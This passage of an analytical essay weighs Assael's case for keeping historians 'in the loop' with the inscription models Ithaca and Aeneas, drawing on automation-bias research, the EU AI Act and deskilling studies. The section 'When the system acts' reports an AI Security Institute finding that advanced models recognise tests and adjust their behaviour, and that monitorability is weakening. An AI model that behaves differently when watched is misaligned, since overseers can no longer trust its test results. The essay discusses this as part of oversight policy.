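This is the analysis behind Assael's claim about modelling historical uncertainty, and it shows the two possibilities clearly. But the heights of the peaks don't settle the debate. Aeneas was trained on dates that historians had assigned, so some agreement with historians is expected. Two peaks could also mean that the text contains language typical of two periods, which would be compatible with Augustus revising an earlier draft, and the chart can't distinguish between these explanations.

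The parallels may be the more useful result here. Aeneas linked the *Res Gestae* to Roman legal documents through subtle similarities in language, a connection that, according to Science News, historians had not noted before. Other scholars can read those documents and decide whether the connection holds without having to assess how Aeneas found it.

### When the explanation becomes prose

In July 2026 the team released the Predicting the Past Skill, the conversational tool that connects Gemini to Ithaca and Aeneas. It runs in Antigravity, Google's platform for AI agents. Durham University (2026) says historians can use it to analyse thousands of texts and produce visualisations without writing code. Sommerschield and colleagues say that language models must be "firmly grounded in evidence and expertise to remain reliable", and that the Skill grounds Gemini by basing its answers on the specialist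 models' outputs.

Keeping the specialist models made sense. In *Ithaca Revisited*, Locaputo, Brunello and colleagues (2026) found that Ithaca substantially outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5, even when GPT-5 received relevant examples retrieved from a collection. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so the gap may have narrowed. Locaputo and colleagues also tested Ithaca on gaps of different sizes and positions, and on texts with different places of origin and topics, and found systematic strengths and weaknesses. A conversational tool could warn users about the weaknesses, but only if its designers build that information in.

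Sommerschield and colleagues demonstrate the Skill on three cases. The first is a curse tablet from Bath, in which a woman named Basilia curses whoever stole her silver ring. Aeneas gives a date and place within the ranges historians have proposed, and the Skill adds a written explanation of which features of the text support that date and place. The team compares this explanation to epigraphic commentary.

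Written commentary is easier to follow than a shaded line of Latin, and the historian can ask follow-up questions about it, such as which other curse tablets use the same phrase or what evidence points to a different date. But Aeneas produces probabilities, shading and parallels, so Gemini has to turn these into reasons. It may give a reason that epigraphers would accept but that played no part in Aeneas's prediction. Since scholars have already published the Bath tablet, Gemini's training data may even include commentary on it. Basing the answer on Aeneas's output can keep the date faithful to Aeneas's prediction, but it doesn't guarantee that every reason given for the date contributed to that prediction.

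Prose can also hide uncertainty that the earlier displays made visible. A chart with two peaks shows both possibilities, whereas a paragraph can mention the second in a subordinate clause or leave it out. The findings of Bansal and Jain suggest that a persuasive explanation could make historians less likely to notice an error. The three cases are demonstrations by the tool's developers, so they don't show how often this would happen. A useful experiment would give two groups of historians the same predictions, some of them wrong, include the prose for only one group, and count how many wrong predictions each group rejected.

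The other two cases involve collections of texts rather than single texts. One begins with an altar from Mainz that a Roman official dedicated in AD 211 to the Aufaniae, a group of Germanic mother-goddesses. The Skill restores damaged text and compares the altar with similar dedications to trace how the cult spread as people moved around the empire. The other uses lead tablets from Dodona, in north-west Greece, on which visitors wrote questions for the oracle. Many are very fragmentary, and the Skill analyses them together to reconstruct the community that visited the sanctuary.

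The historian's job is harder at this scale. With IG II² 116, historians choose among 20 readings of one gap and can examine each one. An account of who visited Dodona may depend on hundreds of readings and attributions, which the Skill can process in minutes but a person would need far longer to check. Random errors might largely cancel out across a collection, but systematic ones would not. For example, if the model tended to assign doubtful tablets to regions with many surviving inscriptions, those regions would seem to have sent more visitors than they did. Historians could check a random sample of the tablets by hand to estimate how often the model is wrong and whether its errors are systematic.

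## How the case compares with debates on human oversight

In his 2024 slides, Assael recommends "human-in-the-loop" work but doesn't say what the person must be able to do. People use the phrase for at least three arrangements, and evidence for one doesn't apply to the others. An epigrapher who picks one of Ithaca's 20 readings and a historian who reviews an AI's account of hundreds of lead tablets are both "in the loop", but only the epigrapher can check everything the model produced.

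### Advice, approval and control

Sometimes the phrase means advice, where a model makes suggestions that a person can use or ignore. It can also mean approval, where the model's output has no effect until a person accepts it, as when a bank employee has to confirm the software's recommendation to refuse a loan. Or it can mean control, where a system acts without needing approval each time, while people watch it and can correct or stop it.

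Assael's published case is about AI that advises people. The output of Ithaca or Aeneas has no effect unless a historian uses it. In his published remarks, he has not argued that people should approve AI decisions in other fields, or that they can keep control of systems that act on their own. His slides mention DeepMind's tests of dangerous capabilities, but those tests measure what a model can do and don't determine who should supervise it.

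Approving a model's output demands more of a person than considering its advice. A bad suggestion does no harm if people ignore it, but an approver has to rule on every output, which takes time to examine each case, skill to recognise a mistake and the authority to refuse. Even then, approval may not improve the results. In the Aeneas study, historians who saw the model's dates were no more accurate than the model alone, so requiring a historian to approve every date would have added work without reducing the average error.

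Control requires less attention to each output, but people need to find out what the system is doing, recognise trouble before it causes damage, and stop the system without causing new harm. An autonomous system also carries on if its supervisor does nothing, whereas Ithaca produces no restoration unless a historian uses it.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act covers all three arrangements in one article. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, applies to "high-risk" systems. Their makers must enable overseers to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse any output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

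Article 14 requires explicit approval only when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. National or EU lawmakers can waive the two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

None of this applies to high-risk systems yet, because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed it. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the Annex III uses. Restoring inscriptions doesn't resemble any of the regulated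 decisions in those fields, so Article 14 is unlikely to bind Assael's team, though it is still a useful comparison.

By that comparison, Ithaca does well on several points. The team has published its error rates, and historians can see its alternatives and probabilities and disregard any of its suggestions. Automation bias is harder to deal with. The Act requires makers to help overseers "remain aware" of it, but a person can know about a bias and still act on it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, also finds that the Act's focus on the makers of AI doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, an epigrapher with a deadline could check Aeneas's suggestions much less thoroughly than one with a free month, even if both used the same version.

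In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave written cases and ChatGPT's recommendations to doctors who had completed a course on AI and so had good reason to be aware of the problem. Doctors who received some deliberately wrong recommendations scored about 73%, against 85% for those who received only correct ones. That difference overstates how far the errors misled doctors, because correct advice also helped the second group. Still, the doctors' training did not enable them to make up for the bad advice.

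### When the system acts

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on governments to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, in ways people could not fully understand or be sure of controlling. He wants the G20 countries to agree on four safeguards during Britain's presidency in 2027. The most relevant here is that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. The others concern openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI beneficial and out of the hands of bad actors. Two days before the announcement, Burnham discussed the risks with Demis Hassabis, chair of Google DeepMind, where Assael works.

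Assael's remark about putting the human at the centre of the design sounds similar, but he was talking about a research tool, while Burnham was talking about systems that might become more capable than the people responsible for them. The prime minister quoted a letter from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, according to a transcript published by the MP Liam Byrne (Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). In the letter, the institute warned that companies already use AI to build their next models, and said it was "highly uncertain" how far this would go. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the institute also said current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems.

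People can only step in if they can see that something is wrong. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported on the institute's tests of new models before release in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. They found that many of the properties that make AI agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

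Checking an agent is harder than choosing among Ithaca's 20 restorations. Ithaca's list is short, every item is a possible answer to the same question, and the historian can test each one against the grammar and the rest of the line. An agent may take hundreds of steps, any of which could matter, and steps that look harmless individually may be harmful in combination. Historians also have time to review a restoration, and a later editor can correct a bad one, whereas an agent may delete a file or send a message before anyone reviews the action.

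People also learn less from testing an agent than from testing Ithaca. Ithaca processes a gap that researchers have made in an intact text like any other gap, so its test score is a fair guide to how it will do on similar texts. But in a May 2026 report, which it summarises in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the AI Security Institute notes that the most advanced models can increasingly recognise when researchers are testing them and adjust their behaviour. This makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour afterwards. The institute judges that existing oversight methods still largely work for today's systems, but it is concerned that they depend on features that may not last, such as models reasoning in text that people can read.

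The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers commonly use one AI system to watch another because no person could read everything that agents do. That moves the human further from the work, and someone has to decide when to trust the monitor, just as they do with the agent.

The team's 2026 conversational tool falls between these cases. It carries out several steps of an analysis, but it still produces advice that a historian can reject. The historian therefore faces some of the difficulty of checking an agent, without the risk of irreversible actions.

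### Fields where someone can check the answer

Assael's argument assumes that experts will continue to add something that the models lack. That can change quickly for one part of an expert's job, as it has in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), along with a version in Lean, a language that lets software check every step. Mathematicians no longer have to check each step themselves, but they still have to confirm that the formal statement in Lean expresses the conjecture they had in mind, and they will want to understand why the proof works.

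Software cannot verify a restoration of a lost line of Greek as it can a mathematical proof, so most restorations will always be conjectures. Historians therefore have reason to keep weighing the alternatives, and this is probably the strongest ground for expecting their role to outlast that of mathematicians as checkers of proofs.

The fact that nobody can verify a restoration of a real gap is a weaker defence of historians' judgement than it seems, because it doesn't show that their choices are better than the model's. On artificial gaps, where the original text is known, Ithaca alone did far better than historians alone. Historians could therefore keep the final say in their field partly because their mistakes are hard to detect.

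In medicine, later tests or the course of a disease often reveal whether a diagnosis was right. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study in which an AI system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests. The physicians could consult reference materials. The AI was right on 83% of very hard cases and the physicians on 36%, compared with 80% and 47% on more typical emergency cases. These scores don't measure how well the AI and doctors would do together. But Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis found that teams tend to do worse than the AI alone when the AI is much better than the human, and with a 47-point gap, a doctor would have many chances to overrule a correct diagnosis.

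Some reasons to keep a doctor in charge don't depend on average accuracy. A patient may want someone who can explain the choice and answer for it, and simulated cases leave out much of what happens in a consulting room. Historians could make a similar case, because an editor who signs an edition of an inscription takes responsibility for its contents. Assael hasn't relied on that argument. His case rests mainly on complementarity, which a better model could overturn.

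### Keeping the skill to check

Even if experts are needed now, using AI may make them less able to check its work. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) reports results from four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards.

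The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. The result is still worrying, because these experienced doctors had learned to find adenomas long before they used the AI. A student who learns with the AI from the start might never acquire the skill.

Nobody has run a comparable study of epigraphers. Students presumably learn which phrases belong to which city and period by searching for parallels. If Aeneas does most of the searching, they will read more relevant parallels and fewer irrelevant ones, and it isn't clear whether they will end up knowing more or less. Epigraphers might not notice they were losing the skill, since they get almost no feedback on how they restore real gaps. As a safeguard, students could restore texts themselves before seeing the model's suggestions, as the historians in the Aeneas study did.

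### What historians say about AI

Historians mostly debate general-purpose chatbots, though some also discuss Ithaca. Bhadrajee Hewage, a historian of Buddhism who writes for the Institute of Historical Research, includes it among the tools he thinks will transform the field for the better. He expects AI to let historians spend more energy on interpretation and less on finding material. Gilman is more enthusiastic in *AI Is the Historiographical Wave of the Future*, calling language models "a thrilling new frontier" that will augment the historian's curiosity and intuition.

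Jo Guldi, who uses computers to analyse large collections of historical texts, also welcomes the technology but wants historians to help build it. In a 2024 interview, Baxter, Mandur and Stroyan's *The Historian's Role in an Age of AI*, she complains that computer scientists designed ChatGPT without historians in mind, and that it doesn't distinguish between a primary source and a blog post summarising a book. Assael's partnership with Sommerschield is close to what Guldi is asking for. It also avoids a problem that the Cambridge historian Chris Campbell describes in *The Historian in the Age of AI* (2025). He notes that researchers behind a 2025 study of the French Revolution used ChatGPT to extract data from a single book published in 1932, then claimed to have settled a long-running debate. They were epidemiologists, mathematicians and economists, and none was a professional historian.

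Other historians worry that AI will make historical answers look easier to reach than they are. *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of "instant history"* (Finn and Khosrowi, 2026) examines chatbots that use an archive's documents to answer questions. The European Parliament's chatbot, which runs on Anthropic's Claude, bases each answer on at most ten documents from a checked set of 75,000, out of 1.5 million in the archive. A user who reads only the answer won't see how much the system left out. Finn and Khosrowi support using such tools to find documents, but they object to presenting search and interpretation as the same service. They suggest calling the output a "document synthesis" so that nobody mistakes it for finished history.

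Aeneas lists parallels separately, so it keeps the two apart better than those chatbots do, but the conversational tool combines them again. Marnie Hughes-Warrington, a philosopher of history who took part in the interview with Guldi, observes that histories written by AI tend to leave out the "ifs", "buts" and "maybes" that professional historians use to mark uncertainty. Ithaca keeps the "maybes" by giving probabilities. Stuart Dunn of King's College London raises a related concern in the college's *From archives to algorithms* (2025), that some people may treat AI-generated material as fact even where it fills a gap in the historical record. Epigraphers already know this problem as "history from square brackets", but AI greatly increases the number of conjectures.

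A third group holds that people cannot hand over interpretation at all. A Cambridge researcher who taught themselves to program, quoted in King's College's *Digital history*, came to value more what "cannot be automated or delegated to AI". Hewage agrees despite his enthusiasm. He writes that historians take evidence apart, put it in new contexts and use it to challenge what everyone believes, and that AI alone can't do this. At the King's College London event, Vincent Hiribarren described testing AI on archives about the war in Cameroon between 1945 and 1971. It took under five minutes to process what he had read in three or four days, but it gave vague answers to complex questions, speculated, and repeated the language of its sources, which in war records can mean adopting one side's description of events.

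Ithaca's support for the later dating of the disputed Athenian decrees is a partial counterexample to Hewage's claim. But historians had already proposed that dating and chosen the decrees to test, so people first had to see that the consensus was worth questioning. It is an open question whether more capable systems will also recognize when a consensus is worth questioning, and we can't settle it by testing 2025 chatbots.

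### Fewer historians, even if AI doesn't replace them

An AI tool can assist experts and still reduce how many of them universities train or hire. If one epigrapher with Aeneas can do the work that used to take three, a university might keep all three and publish three times as many inscriptions, or it might employ only one.

Campbell shows how a claim about AI's abilities can matter even if it is wrong. In July 2025 Microsoft researchers ranked historians second among all occupations for "AI applicability", with 91% of their work activities overlapping with what AI can do. The researchers compared some 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot with very general descriptions of each job, which reduced collecting evidence from archives, court records and diaries to "gather info from various sources". They counted a task as complete if the user was satisfied or another AI model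 judged that Copilot had done it, and nobody checked whether the history was accurate. The researchers warned against concluding that such jobs would disappear, but news outlets still reported that historians were at risk.

The history profession was already shrinking when those reports appeared. Campbell cites closures of history departments and a planned 60% cut in one type of doctoral place funded by Britain's Arts and Humanities Research Council. Neither he nor Gilman shows that AI caused such cuts, and Gilman blames university administrators and the collapse of research funding. But an administrator looking for savings could cite a high AI score, or a tool that dates inscriptions in seconds, as a reason not to fill a post.

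Assael's case depends on people who can tell when a restoration is wrong, so it would be weaker if the number of trained epigraphers fell while more people used Aeneas. Counting epigraphy posts and doctoral places over the coming years would show whether the number of epigraphers is falling, although cuts that began for other reasons would make it hard to tell how much the tools contributed.
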